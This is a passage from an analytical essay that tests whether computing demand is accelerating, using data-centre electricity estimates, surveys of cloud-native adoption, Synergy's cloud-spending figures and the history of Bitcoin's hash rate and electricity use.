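where p is computations per kilowatt-hour at full load, and u is the fraction of that efficiency which machines reach in everyday use. Idle servers still draw power, so u is well below 1 for a lightly loaded machine. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The rest goes mostly to cooling.

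Both u and PUE improved substantially in the 2010s. In the model of Masanet and colleagues, PUE fell by 25% and the number of servers per instance fell by a factor of five. Together these changes would cut the electricity per instance by a factor of 6.7, slightly more than the roughly 6.2 calculated from the totals. So the average server and its share of the other equipment used about as much electricity as before, and nearly all the gain came from running more instances on each server and using less electricity for cooling.

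These gains have limits. Bashir and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2000 average efficiency, including idle time, kept doubling about every 1.5 years, while the doubling time for efficiency at full load lengthened to 2.6 years. If both figures are right, u must have risen by about 22% a year, which would make it almost five times higher in eight years. Because u can't exceed 1, it can't keep rising at that rate for long. Gains from better cooling are limited too. The industry's average PUE was still about 1.57 in 2021, so cutting it to the ideal value of 1 would have given a one-time efficiency improvement of only about 1.57 times.

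### Working through the figures for 2025

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use at data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50%. The IEA's figures don't include a matching estimate of how much computing was done per unit of electricity, so any estimate of the growth in computing depends on the efficiency gain one assumes.

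| Assumed gain in efficiency per year | Basis for the assumption | Implied growth in computing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No improvement | 17% |
| 8% | Chosen to match the growth in instances from 2010 to 2018 | 26% |
| 25% | Electricity per instance, 2010–2018 | 46% |
| 31% | Full-load efficiency since 2000 | 53% |
| 54% | Koomey's original trend | 80% |

A range from 17% to 80% is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but it can be compared with growth in the 2010s. Data-centre computing grew faster in 2025 than between 2010 and 2018 unless the efficiency gain had dropped from 25% a year to less than 8%. If capacity grew by 35% a year in the 2010s, as in the rough calculation above, the 8% threshold rises to about 15%.

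Efficiency gains have probably slowed, for the reasons just given. They seem unlikely to have fallen below 8% while new chips keep getting more efficient and operators are buying so many of them, though a fall below 15% is more plausible. The electricity figures are therefore evidence that computing growth in data centres has accelerated since the 2010s, but they are not conclusive and don't show how large any acceleration was.

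The IEA reports that the electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Multiplying this by the 50% growth in electricity use would give a fifteenfold rise in the number of tasks, if the kind of task stayed fixed. Computing would rise by less, because much of the saving comes from software that needs fewer operations per task, which doesn't raise e, the number of cycles per kilowatt-hour. The kinds of task have also changed. The IEA notes that making video, or having a model reason at length or work as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

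The specialised sites also still accounted for a minority of data-centre electricity. If their use grew by 50% and the total by 17%, their share in 2024 was at most about a third, unless use at all the other sites fell. The IEA found from satellite tracking that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of more than doubling every year. Their electricity use may grow more slowly, since operators fill new buildings with servers gradually.

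### Whether electricity use has accelerated

No single source covers 2005 to 2025, but several estimates together give an outline. The American figures come from government-backed studies quoted by Bashir and colleagues. The 2024 value is calculated from the IEA's total and growth rate for 2025.

| Period | Area | Change in data-centre electricity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | United States | +24% | 4.4% |
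| 2010–2014 | United States | +4% | 1.0% |
| 2010–2018 | World | 194 to 205 TWh | 0.7% |
| 2018–2024 | World, two sources joined | 205 to about 415 TWh | 12% |
| 2024–2025 | World | about 415 to 485 TWh | 17% |

Growth in electricity use slowed sharply after 2010, stayed close to zero for most of that decade and then picked up. The newest global estimate in the 2022 Amherst paper ended in 2018, before the electricity figures showed any sign of acceleration.

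The growth rate in the 2018 to 2024 row is uncertain because it compares an estimate by Masanet and colleagues for 2018 with the IEA's for 2024. If the IEA's method would have given a 2018 figure 50% higher, growth would have been 5% a year. The acceleration would then have come later, but it would still appear in the data, since the 17% growth for 2025 comes from the IEA alone. But one year is a short period, and the IEA doesn't expect the rate to keep rising. Its central projection of 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 implies growth of 14% a year. Its projected tripling of use at AI-focused sites implies 25% a year, half their 2025 rate. The main reason it gives for doubting faster growth in the near term is a shortage of chips, memory and grid connections.

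### The forecasts that failed, and the dispute over the low estimate

In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data-centre electricity use would double if past trends continued, but the 24% rise between 2005 and 2010 fell far short of that. Later in the 2010s, several widely quoted analyses concluded that the electricity use of the world's data centres had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Masanet and colleagues wrote their paper largely to rebut these analyses. They argued that such forecasts extrapolate from demand for services and overlook gains in efficiency.

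A small error in the assumed rate of efficiency improvement can greatly change an estimate of electricity use. Suppose demand grows as fast as data-centre traffic did, at 35% a year. If the traffic handled per unit of electricity rises by 20% a year, electricity use grows about 2.6-fold in eight years. If it rises by 34% a year, electricity use grows by only 6% over the same period. The calculation of computing growth from the IEA's figures is just as sensitive, but there a faster efficiency improvement raises the estimate.

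Not everyone accepts the rebuttal. Bashir and colleagues cite higher estimates from the Borderstep Institute in Germany, the French think tank the Shift Project, and two other groups of researchers. Ralph Hintemann of Borderstep stated his objection in the title of a 2018 paper, *Efficiency Gains are Not Enough*. These estimates came out before Masanet's, so they are alternatives to it more than replies. The gap between them persists partly because companies disclose so little. Koomey and his co-authors themselves asked for better data collection.

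The critics disagree with Masanet and colleagues about electricity use, but this doesn't change the estimate of computing demand in the 2010s, because the count of instances doesn't depend on electricity. If electricity use doubled in a decade, it grew by 7% a year, and with instances growing by 26%, efficiency improved by 18% a year instead of 25%. This affects the comparison with 2025, because a fall in efficiency gains from 18% to 8% is more plausible than one from 25% to 8%. The case for acceleration is therefore somewhat weaker if the critics are right.

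The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* lists Koomey and Simon Hinterholzer of Borderstep, one from each camp, among its reviewers, though reviewers don't necessarily endorse a report. The report's newer projection for 2030 is 4.6 times Masanet's figure for 2018. The forecasts of a tripling or quadrupling were still wrong about the 2010s, because they started from a higher level and assumed that growth was already under way, but they now look less foolish as forecasts of how fast electricity use could grow.

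## What surveys of cloud-native software and cloud spending show

Totals for data centres don't reveal which kinds of computing grew. The first kind Bashir and colleagues named was cloud-native software, and their only support was a figure that 75% of companies were focusing on developing cloud-native applications. That figure is not evidence about the growth of computing. Cloud providers' revenue reflects much of the same computing and is far better evidence. It didn't support the claim that demand was accelerating when the paper appeared, but it has given the claim considerable support since late 2023.

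### Where the 75% comes from

Tigera, which sells container security software, published the number in a press release on 4 May 2022 (Tigera, 2022). VentureBeat reported that Tigera had hired Dimensional Research to survey people at companies with at least ten employees. All 304 respondents worked in security or IT and had direct responsibility for containers.

That last condition biases the result the most. A company that employs somebody to look after containers already uses cloud-native software to some degree, and companies without such a person couldn't enter the sample. Suppose 40% of companies have one. If 75% of those focus on cloud-native applications and none of the others do, the true share is 30%. The sampling error for 304 people is much smaller than this bias, at about five percentage points either way.

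The survey was mainly about security. According to Tigera, 96% of companies said that cloud-native challenges slowed their releases, and 98% needed container security, which Tigera sells. Tigera's commercial interest doesn't make the 75% figure false, but the question was not designed to measure computing demand.

Getting from a share of companies to an amount of computing takes two more quantities:

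cloud-native computing = N × s × k

Here N is the number of companies, s is the share that run cloud-native software, and k is the number of cycles this software executes per adopting company in a year. The growth factor of the total is the product of the growth factors of N, s and k. Tigera's figure is a single measurement of something close to s, since it is the share developing such software, some of which may never run at any scale. A growth factor requires at least two measurements, and a test for acceleration requires at least three. The survey did not measure k, which varies enormously between companies, since a bank with a hundred thousand containers and a firm with twelve each count as one company.

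### What repeated surveys can add

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) has repeated its survey for years, so the results can at least show a direction. In the September 2025 edition, 98% of the 628 respondents said their organisations used cloud-native techniques. The share using them extensively was 54% in 2023, then 60% and 59% in the next two surveys. Kubernetes is the most common program for starting, stopping and distributing containers across many machines. Among container users, the share running it in production rose from 66% to 82%.

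These shares are near their ceiling. The 98% can grow by only another 2%, and the 82% by 22%, even if adopters' use of computing is growing very quickly. Early in an S-curve, the share s grows quickly while the first adopters are only running trials. Adoption surveys therefore tend to overstate growth in computing at the start and understate it at the end.

The drop from 60% to 59% is well within the sampling error, which is about four points for a sample of that size. The sample also wasn't random. CNCF promoted its 2022 survey on social media and through its own and the Linux Foundation's websites, which mostly reach people already interested in cloud-native software.

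A larger survey shows how easily a change in method can produce an apparent trend. SlashData (2026) questioned more than 12,500 developers in 100 countries for CNCF between December 2025 and January 2026. Among backend developers, who write the parts of a program that run on servers, 40% reported using containers. The figure had been above 60% in every survey from late 2020 until SlashData changed its definition. Comparing the figures without accounting for that change would suggest a sharp fall in container use.

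Most of it comes from a change in who counts as a backend developer. SlashData now includes people who build the server side of websites, many of whom use ready-made services that hide the containers. When SlashData modelled the old group, it estimated container use at 58%.

SlashData suspects that reported container use also fell because fewer developers handle containers themselves. Many companies now have a platform team that runs the containers, while the other developers just hand over their code. The share of backend developers with no standard platform or practices of this kind fell from 20% to 12% in the same six months that reported container use fell by six points. Developers whose code runs in a container may truthfully answer that they haven't used one, so reported use can fall while the number of containers rises.

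In the same report, SlashData estimates that the number of cloud-native developers in the world rose from 15.6 million to 19.9 million in those six months, an annual rate of 63%. But the share of backend developers it classes as cloud-native fell from 58% to 52%, after rising from 49% six months earlier. SlashData suggests that the 58% may have been a fluke. These figures could be used to argue for either acceleration or a slump, but they count developers and don't measure computing.

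### New work and moved work

Bashir and colleagues make the best case for the surveys when they argue that cloud-native development is a sign of new demand. The argument has some merit, because a company that writes applications for the cloud is doing more than moving old ones there. Tigera also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that over 95% of new digital workloads would run on cloud-native platforms by 2025, up from 30% in 2021. Cloud-native software makes it easy to use more computing, since a team can start another service without ordering a machine. If heavy use follows adoption, a surge in adoption around 2021 could have been an early sign of faster growth in demand a few years later.

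But a new application often replaces an old one. The share of new workloads on cloud-native platforms can go from 30% to 95% while the number of new workloads stays the same. Cloud-native platforms also stop idle copies of a service, so a company may need fewer machines for the same work. Adoption might still make computing grow faster, but testing this requires figures on the volume of computing.

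Migration to the cloud was large. In an article by S&P Global (2021), Daniel Ives of Wedbush Securities estimated that 40% of companies' workloads were in the cloud and expected 45% by the end of the year. That increase would raise the number of workloads in the cloud by 12.5% even with no new work. Spending on cloud infrastructure grew by 37% in the year to the third quarter of 2021. If the move took a year and spending per workload held steady, new work accounts for growth of about 22% (1.37 / 1.125 ≈ 1.22). The pandemic also sped up migration. Synergy Research Group's *COVID-19 Boosts Cloud Service Spending by $1.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2020) attributes about three percentage points of growth in the third quarter of 2020 to changes in companies' behaviour, including a faster move out of their own server rooms.

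So Bashir and colleagues were probably right that much of the cloud's growth was new demand. But the figure of about 22% growth in new work covers only one year and relies on one analyst's estimate of the shares, so it doesn't show whether growth was speeding up.

### A decade of cloud spending

Synergy has estimated companies' spending on cloud infrastructure services every quarter for over a decade, largely from the providers' accounts. The total covers rented machines, rented platforms such as databases, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. It leaves out finished software that people use over the internet.

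The table compares third quarters and gives the growth rates that Synergy first announced. Synergy revises older totals, so growth calculated from consecutive rows doesn't always match these rates exactly. Some rows come from press reports: Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases* (undated, but its revenue figure fits 2015), Computer Weekly's *Cloud infrastructure services market growth soars in Q3* for 2020, IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy* (2022), and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

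| Third quarter | Spending, billions of dollars | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | over 6 | over 50% |
| 2016 | over 8 | 50% |
| 2017 | 12 | over 40% |
| 2018 | over 17 | 45% |
| 2019 | over 24 | 37% |
| 2020 | 32.8 | 33% |
| 2021 | 45.4 | 37% |
| 2022 | 57.5 | 24% |
| 2023 | 68.1 | 18% |
| 2024 | 83.8 | 23% |
| 2025 | 106.9 | 28% |
| 2026 | 168 | 55% |

Growth in cloud spending slowed from 50% in 2016, according to Synergy Research Group's *Amazon Dominates Public IaaS and Ahead in PaaS* (2016), to 37% in 2019, according to its *Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba Strengthen their Grip* (2019). Two temporary rises interrupted the longer decline. The rate rose for two consecutive quarters in 2015. It rose again in early 2018, after a full-year rate of 44% in 2017, to slightly more than the 45% reported in the group's *The Leading Cloud Providers Increase Their Market Share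 Again* (2018).

When the Amherst paper came out in June 2022, the newest growth figure available was 34%, for the first quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Huge Cloud Market Still Growing at 34% Per Year* (2022) notes that growth had been between 34% and 40% in eleven of the past twelve quarters. Growth was therefore exponential at a fairly steady rate, after several years of slowing. In June 2022, Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, said he expected growth rates in the cloud markets to "inevitably tail off", generally to between 10% and 30% a year over the next five years (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research*, 2022).

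He was right for a while. Part of the drop in 2022 came from exchange rates, because a strong dollar reduces the value of foreign sales when Synergy converts them. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Grows by 29% Despite Strong Currency Headwinds* (2022) reports that second-quarter growth would have been about six percentage points higher at constant exchange rates. Third-quarter growth would have been over 30%. But the slowdown continued. Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023) reports that, as of the third quarter of 2023, spending had exceeded its year-earlier level by $10–11 billion for five quarters in a row. A constant yearly increase in dollars is linear growth, which flattens on a logarithmic chart.

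Year-on-year growth then began to speed up. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) counted four successive increases in the growth rate, and by the third quarter of 2026 there had been twelve. The last few were the largest. Growth was 25% in the second quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone*, and over the next five quarters it was 28%, about 31%, 35%, 43% and 55%. The 31% is calculated from the $119 billion in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* and the year-earlier figure.

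Twelve consecutive rises in the year-on-year growth rate are stronger evidence of acceleration than they may seem. Year-on-year rates overlap, so a single lasting jump in quarterly growth would raise them for only four quarters. The rate rises only when spending grows by a larger percentage from the previous quarter than it did in the same quarter a year earlier, and this happened in every quarter for three years.

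The unbroken rise in the growth rate depends on revised figures. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Jumped to $330 billion in 2024* (2025) initially reported growth of 22% for the last quarter of 2024, one percentage point lower than in the previous quarter. That dip matters little next to the overall rise from 18% to 55%.

A curved fit misses the change here, as it does with Nvidia's sales. Fitting the logarithms of the eleven totals from 2016 to 2026 gives a c of −0.008, with a standard error of 0.003. (Where Synergy says only that a total was "over" a round figure, the fit uses that figure.) This looks like clear evidence of slowing, but the fitted curve has growth falling from 44% a year in 2016 to 23% in 2026, when actual growth was 55%. Starting the fit in 2022 gives a c of +0.04, but starting at a low point chosen with hindsight will produce a positive number.

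The acceleration looks more impressive given the market's size than it does against past growth rates. Growth of 43% in the second quarter of 2026 was the highest in eight years, so until then the market had only returned to the rates of the 2010s. Growth reached 55% the following quarter, roughly the 2015 rate, but in a market about 28 times as large. Dinsdale had expected a slowdown on the sensible grounds that huge markets can't keep growing fast, but growth sped up instead.

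### What the rise in spending proves

A second tracker gives similar figures for 2025. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* puts third-quarter growth at 25%, three points below Synergy's rate. The 2026 figure needs more care because it includes a jump that could come from a change in what the series covers. Spending rose by about $25 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the largest quarterly increase on record a year earlier was $7.5 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* (2025).

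Haranas reports that Synergy's top 20 providers now include the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, SpaceX with its AI subsidiary xAI, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Some of these companies are also large customers of other providers. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Both are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out machines for AI. Suppose Anthropic sells a customer $100 of access to its models and pays a neocloud $60 for the machines. If both sums count as cloud revenue, the total is $160 for the same computing. Synergy doesn't say in its releases for the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 whether it subtracts such payments.

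It is still possible to set a rough lower limit on growth without double counting. SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and OpenAI together had about 8% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, or $13 billion. Synergy's total for the third quarter of 2025 now stands at $108 billion, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). If the four companies are removed from the 2026 total and nothing is removed from the 2025 total, growth is still about 43%. The true limit may be a few points lower, because the shares are rounded and smaller neoclouds remain in the count. Double counting could explain part of the latest jump in growth, but it can't explain the climb from 18%.

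Synergy Research Group credits generative AI with at least half of the increase in cloud revenue between late 2022 and the end of 2024. This estimate includes growth from AI improvements to older services, which is hard to separate from ordinary growth. The figures for services that exist only for AI are firmer. Those services grew by 165% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026).

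AI services are growing fast enough for their rising share of revenue alone to make the whole market's growth accelerate. Suppose that they grow by 165% every year and everything else grows by 18%, the rate of the whole market in 2023. Their share of revenue would then need to have risen from 17% to just under a third to produce the 43% growth reported for the year to the second quarter of 2026. At these rates, the whole market would have grown by 30% the year before and would grow by 64% the year after, even though neither part's growth rate changes. The market actually grew by 25% in the earlier year, so the model doesn't fit exactly, and something else probably accelerated too.

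Bashir and colleagues probably had this mechanism in mind, but it depended on a part of computing that was too small to have much effect in 2022. The mechanism also stops working once AI services make up most of the market, because the total can then grow no faster than they do, and their own growth rate will probably have fallen by then.

These spending figures don't measure how much computing was bought. If the price of a unit of computing fell by 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2023, spending growth of 18% bought 47% more computing (1.18 divided by 0.8). In the latest year spending grew by 55%, so prices would have had to rise by 5% for the amount of computing to grow no faster than before. That would be a large swing in prices for a market that includes storage, databases and ordinary servers, but it is possible with rents for AI chips rising in 2026. However, a dollar spent on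 AI chips buys far more arithmetic than a dollar spent on a general-purpose server, so the shift towards AI makes spending understate the growth in operations.

Figures for cloud spending also leave out the computing that big companies do for themselves, such as training a model on their own chips instead of rented machines. Spending on cloud services can also grow at a different rate from spending on cloud data centres. Synergy Research Group's *A Robust and Flourishing Cloud Ecosystem Hits $427 Billion* (2024) reports that in the first half of 2024 cloud services grew by 21% and spending on cloud data centres by 30%. For a long time before that, services had grown much faster than data-centre spending.

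Some of the latest rise in cloud spending is profit. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) gives sales and operating income for two of the three largest providers. Subtracting operating income from sales gives their operating costs, which should follow the amount of computing more closely than sales do.

| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | Growth in sales | Growth in operating income | Growth in operating costs |
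|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 39% | 55% | 31% |
| Google Cloud | 103% | 209% | 69% |

Costs rose fast at both companies, but much more slowly than sales. For Amazon Web Services, the comparison can go back to the third quarter of 2022, when it had sales of $20.5 billion and operating income of $5.4 billion, according to reader comments under IEEE ComSoc's article. From then until the third quarter of 2025, its operating costs grew by about 13% a year, less than half as fast as in the following year. Costs include wages, electricity and the higher price of memory, so they don't directly measure computing either. But wider profit margins can't explain why costs accelerated.

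## What cryptocurrency mining shows

Cryptocurrency mining, the second of the 2022 paper's three examples, has much better data than cloud-native software. Analysts can work out Bitcoin's hash rate from its public ledger for every year since 2009, and the calculation behind a hash has not changed in that time. The series shows growth slowing. In the two years before the paper, the hash rate grew more slowly than Moore's law. Growth then sped up for two years and slowed again, and in November 2026 the hash rate was lower than a year earlier.

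### Guessing, the target and the difficulty

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length. Bitcoin's, called SHA-256, gives a number of 256 binary digits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one character of the input changes the output completely, so nobody can work backwards from a desired output. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) explains how miners use this function:

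1. A miner gathers waiting transactions into a block and condenses them into a single hash.
2. The miner builds a short header from that hash, the hash of the previous block, the time, the current target and an arbitrary number called the nonce.
3. A machine hashes the header and compares the result with the target.
4. If the result is too high, the machine changes the nonce and tries again.
5. If the result is below the target, the miner sends out the block. Other computers can check the hash in one step, and the miner collects the reward.

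Each guess a miner makes has a tiny chance of winning a block. At the difficulty in force from 27 November 2026, a miner needed about 6 × 10²³ guesses, on average, to win one.

Difficulty measures how low the target is. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days, the software multiplies the difficulty by the ratio of 14 days to the time the blocks took. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the blocks up to 27 November took 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. If the number of machines doubled overnight, blocks would arrive every five minutes until the next adjustment and every ten minutes after it.

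Analysts estimate the hash rate from the difficulty and the time between blocks, rather than by counting guesses directly. Because miners find blocks by chance, a weekly average has a random error of about 3%, which is too small to affect most of the yearly growth factors below.

The number of transactions has almost no effect on the amount of computation. According to Digiconomist, Bitcoin can't process more than about seven transactions a second, whatever the hash rate. Users' fees added only 0.61% to the new coins that miners received in late November. Miners' income therefore comes almost entirely from new coins, and equals the number of those coins, which the software fixes, multiplied by their price.

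### The break-even hash rate

Let R be miners' total income per second, ε the energy one hash takes, and c the price of electricity. Running the network at a hash rate H costs Hεc per second. Miners as a group just cover their electricity bill when this equals R, which gives

H = R / (εc)

Late November 2026 provides figures for each part:

- **Income.** A block paid 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. At a price of $59,864 that was about $188,000 every ten minutes, or $314 a second and $9.9 billion a year.
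- **Energy per hash.** The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate of 190 terawatt-hours a year for December 2025, which is 21.7 gigawatts. The hash rate was then roughly 1,100 exahashes per second (EH/s, where an exahash is a quintillion hashes). Dividing one by the other gives about 20 joules per trillion hashes.
- **Electricity price.** The usual assumption is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.39 × 10⁻⁸ dollars per joule.

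H = 314 / (2 × 10⁻¹¹ × 1.39 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1.13 × 10²¹ hashes per second

The break-even hash rate is therefore 1,130 EH/s, and the actual hash rate was about 1,040. On these figures, miners spent 92% of their income on electricity and had 8% left for machines, buildings and staff. The close match is partly luck, since neither ε nor c is known precisely. At an electricity price of 6 cents, the break-even hash rate would be 940 EH/s and the average miner would be losing money.

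| Change | Break-even hash rate | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,130 EH/s | 198 TWh |
| Coin price halves | 565 EH/s | 99 TWh |
| Machines become twice as efficient | 2,260 EH/s | 198 TWh |
| Electricity price doubles | 565 EH/s | 99 TWh |
| Transactions double, total fees unchanged | 1,130 EH/s | 198 TWh |

Break-even electricity use is R/c, the amount of electricity that mining income can buy, so it doesn't depend on efficiency. More efficient machines only produce more hashes with the same electricity. In the 2022 paper's identity E = d/e, computing demand (d) for mining tends to grow at the same rate as efficiency (e), so efficiency gains save no electricity.

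The formula describes where mining tends to settle, and the adjustment can take years. Miners with wide profit margins may keep all their machines running when the price halves. When margins are thin, the least efficient machines stop first, so electricity use falls by a larger percentage than the hash rate. From week to week, the price and the hash rate are only loosely linked. Between 29 October and 14 November 2026, the price fell from $81,287 to $64,115, blocks slowed to one every 11 minutes, and the software cut the difficulty by 9.1%. Over the next two weeks, the price fell further, but the estimated hash rate rose by 7.6%.

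### Bitcoin's hash rate from 2009 to 2026

The figures to 2024 are year-end values from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The last two rows are for November. They use a hash rate of 1,033 EH/s and an 8% year-on-year fall calculated by the analytics firm Glassnode. Both figures come from 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026).

| Year | Hashes per second | Growth factor | Machines |
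|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8 million | – | Ordinary processors |
| 2010 | 120 billion | 14,800 | Graphics chips arrive |
| 2011 | 8.9 trillion | 76 | Reprogrammable chips arrive |
| 2012 | 23 trillion | 2.6 | |
| 2013 | 10 quadrillion | 434 | Dedicated chips arrive |
| 2014 | 310 quadrillion | 31 | Dedicated chips from here on |
| 2015 | 770 quadrillion | 2.5 | |
| 2016 | 2.4 quintillion | 3.1 | |
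| 2017 | 14.1 quintillion | 5.8 | |
| 2018 | 41 quintillion | 2.9 | |
| 2019 | 97 quintillion | 2.4 | |
| 2020 | 143 quintillion | 1.47 | |
| 2021 | 168 quintillion | 1.18 | |
| 2022 | 253 quintillion | 1.50 | |
| 2023 | 501 quintillion | 1.98 | |
| 2024 | 796 quintillion | 1.59 | |
| 2025 | about 1,120 quintillion | 1.41 (11 months) | |
| 2026 | 1,033 quintillion | 0.92 | |

The factors at the top are so large because mining started from almost nothing and changed hardware twice. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) reports that graphics chips were about six times as efficient at mining as ordinary processors. Dedicated chips, which can only hash, reached miners in 2013 and raised efficiency by much more.

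Growth slowed even without those years. The curved fit used earlier for Nvidia's sales, applied to the thirteen values from 2014 on, gives c = −0.058 (standard error 0.008). The fitted growth factor falls from 3.9 a year to 1.0. Correlated errors make the true uncertainty larger than this standard error, but the estimate is more than seven standard errors below zero.

Most of the slowing happened before 2020. Hash rate grew by a factor of 3.2 a year from 2014 to 2019 and by about 1.5 a year from then to November 2025. The latest year-end growth factors when the 2022 paper appeared were 1.47 and 1.18, which pointed to a slowdown. The second is unusually low because China banned mining in 2021 and many machines there stopped. Growth then rose to 1.50 and 1.98, though some of this apparent acceleration was probably recovery from the ban.

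The break-even formula helps explain the trend. If electricity costs and profit margins stay the same, the growth factor of hash rate equals the growth factor of miners' income multiplied by that of efficiency. The software halves the number of new coins per block about every four years, so the coin price has to rise by 19% a year to keep miners' income constant. Neumueller also reports that efficiency gains have slowed noticeably since 2020, as mining chips approach the same physical limits as other chips. For hash rate growth to accelerate over a long period, the coin price would have to rise ever faster, or hardware would have to make a further series of leaps like that of 2013.

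### Estimating the electricity from income

Hash rate says nothing about electricity use until someone supplies ε, and there is no register of the machines in use. Digiconomist, the 2022 paper's source, avoids the problem by starting from income:

E = sR / c

In April 2024, Digiconomist estimated that miners earned $23.1 billion a year, spent 36% of it on electricity and paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 168 terawatt-hours a year. Its founder, Alex de Vries, told S&P Global that there is "a very direct relationship between prices and electricity consumption".

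The case for using miners' income is that it is public and limits what they can spend, whereas a list of machines misses much of what happens in a real mine. Machines break down, hot climates reduce efficiency, and cooling uses power, so Digiconomist argues that estimates based on such lists are too low.

The weak point is s, the share of mining income spent on electricity. Marc Bevand, on the blog mrb, objected that Digiconomist had set this share at 65%, when electricity for efficient machines took only about 15% of the income they generated at the time. According to Bevand, Digiconomist also credited an economist with a 55% estimate that the economist never made. Bevand has a stake in the argument because he developed the approach that Cambridge's rival index builds on. But the share does vary a lot. Neumüller calculated that the electricity cost of Bitcoin mining was around 50% of income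 until mid-2017 and occasionally exceeded 100% in 2020.

Income in November 2026 would imply electricity use of 72 terawatt-hours a year with the 36% share from April 2024, but 182 with the 92% share calculated above. An analyst can't choose between those shares without knowing something about the machines, and the method was meant to work without that information.

A share that adjusts too slowly also gets the timing wrong. Gagnon, in a guest post for *Bitcoin Magazine*, pointed out that the index stayed at its record of 135.12 terawatt-hours during what was then the largest fall in hash rate ever. That could be right only if miners had replaced hundreds of thousands of efficient machines with millions of old ones. The criticism is fair for daily changes, but it matters less for an average over several years, in which income and spending have more time to adjust to each other. In presenting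 another index, *Bitcoin Magazine* similarly concedes that energy costs should approach the value of the coins over a long enough period, although a few wrong assumptions can distort the result.

### Estimating it from the machines

Cambridge's index begins with the hash rate and a list of over 100 models of mining machine. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* rests on a profitability threshold, which is the break-even formula solved for ε:

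θ = R / (Hc)

The model excludes machines that use more than θ joules per hash, since they lose money on electricity. θ was about 22 joules per trillion hashes at the mining difficulty of 27 November 2026 and an electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine with the average efficiency of June 2024, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put at 28.2 joules per trillion hashes, would have run at a loss.

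The index gives three estimates. The floor assumes that every miner has the most efficient machine on sale, and the ceiling assumes the least efficient one that still makes money. The best guess assumes a mix of profitable machines, weighted towards newer models, and adds 10% for cooling and other overheads. For 2023, the floor was 67 terawatt-hours, the ceiling 240 and the best guess 120, according to the US Energy Information Administration's summary as quoted by ThePricer.

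This method also has flaws, one of which Cambridge found itself. Until August 2023 the index gave every profitable model the same share of the hash rate. When a high coin price made mining very profitable, obsolete machines passed the profitability threshold and were counted in large numbers. For December 2017, the index attributed most of the world's total to machines from 2013 and 2014. Neumueller checked the model against sales by Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. Machines less than a year old accounted for 45% of the computing power Canaan sold from 2017 to 2021, but only 12% in the old model. A new weighting raised that to 21% and cut the electricity estimate from 104.0 to 89.0 terawatt-hours for 2021 and from 105.3 to 95.5 for 2022. Estimated growth between the two years rose from 1% to 7%, but the correction changed each year's estimate by more than this growth.

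The University of Cambridge also surveys mining companies, and reports that its first survey covered 49 firms with 48% of the world's mining. CryptoRank provides the late-2025 figure for both indexes. In the table, the calendar-year values are totals and the others are annual rates at a particular time.

| Date | Digiconomist, TWh | Cambridge index, TWh | Cambridge survey, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
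| 2021 | 135 (record, during the fall in hash rate) | 89 | – |
| 2022 | – | 96 | – |
| 2023 | – | 120 (67–240) | – |
| Early 2024 | 168 (April) | 170 (January) | – |
| June 2024 | – | – | 138 |
| Late 2025 | about 205 | about 205 | 190 (December, preliminary) |

The two indexes differed greatly in 2021 and have been close since. Their recent agreement is some evidence that the level is about right, but both assume electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an error in that figure would affect both. The survey results are lower, and joining them to the index would show a fall in early 2024 that probably never happened.

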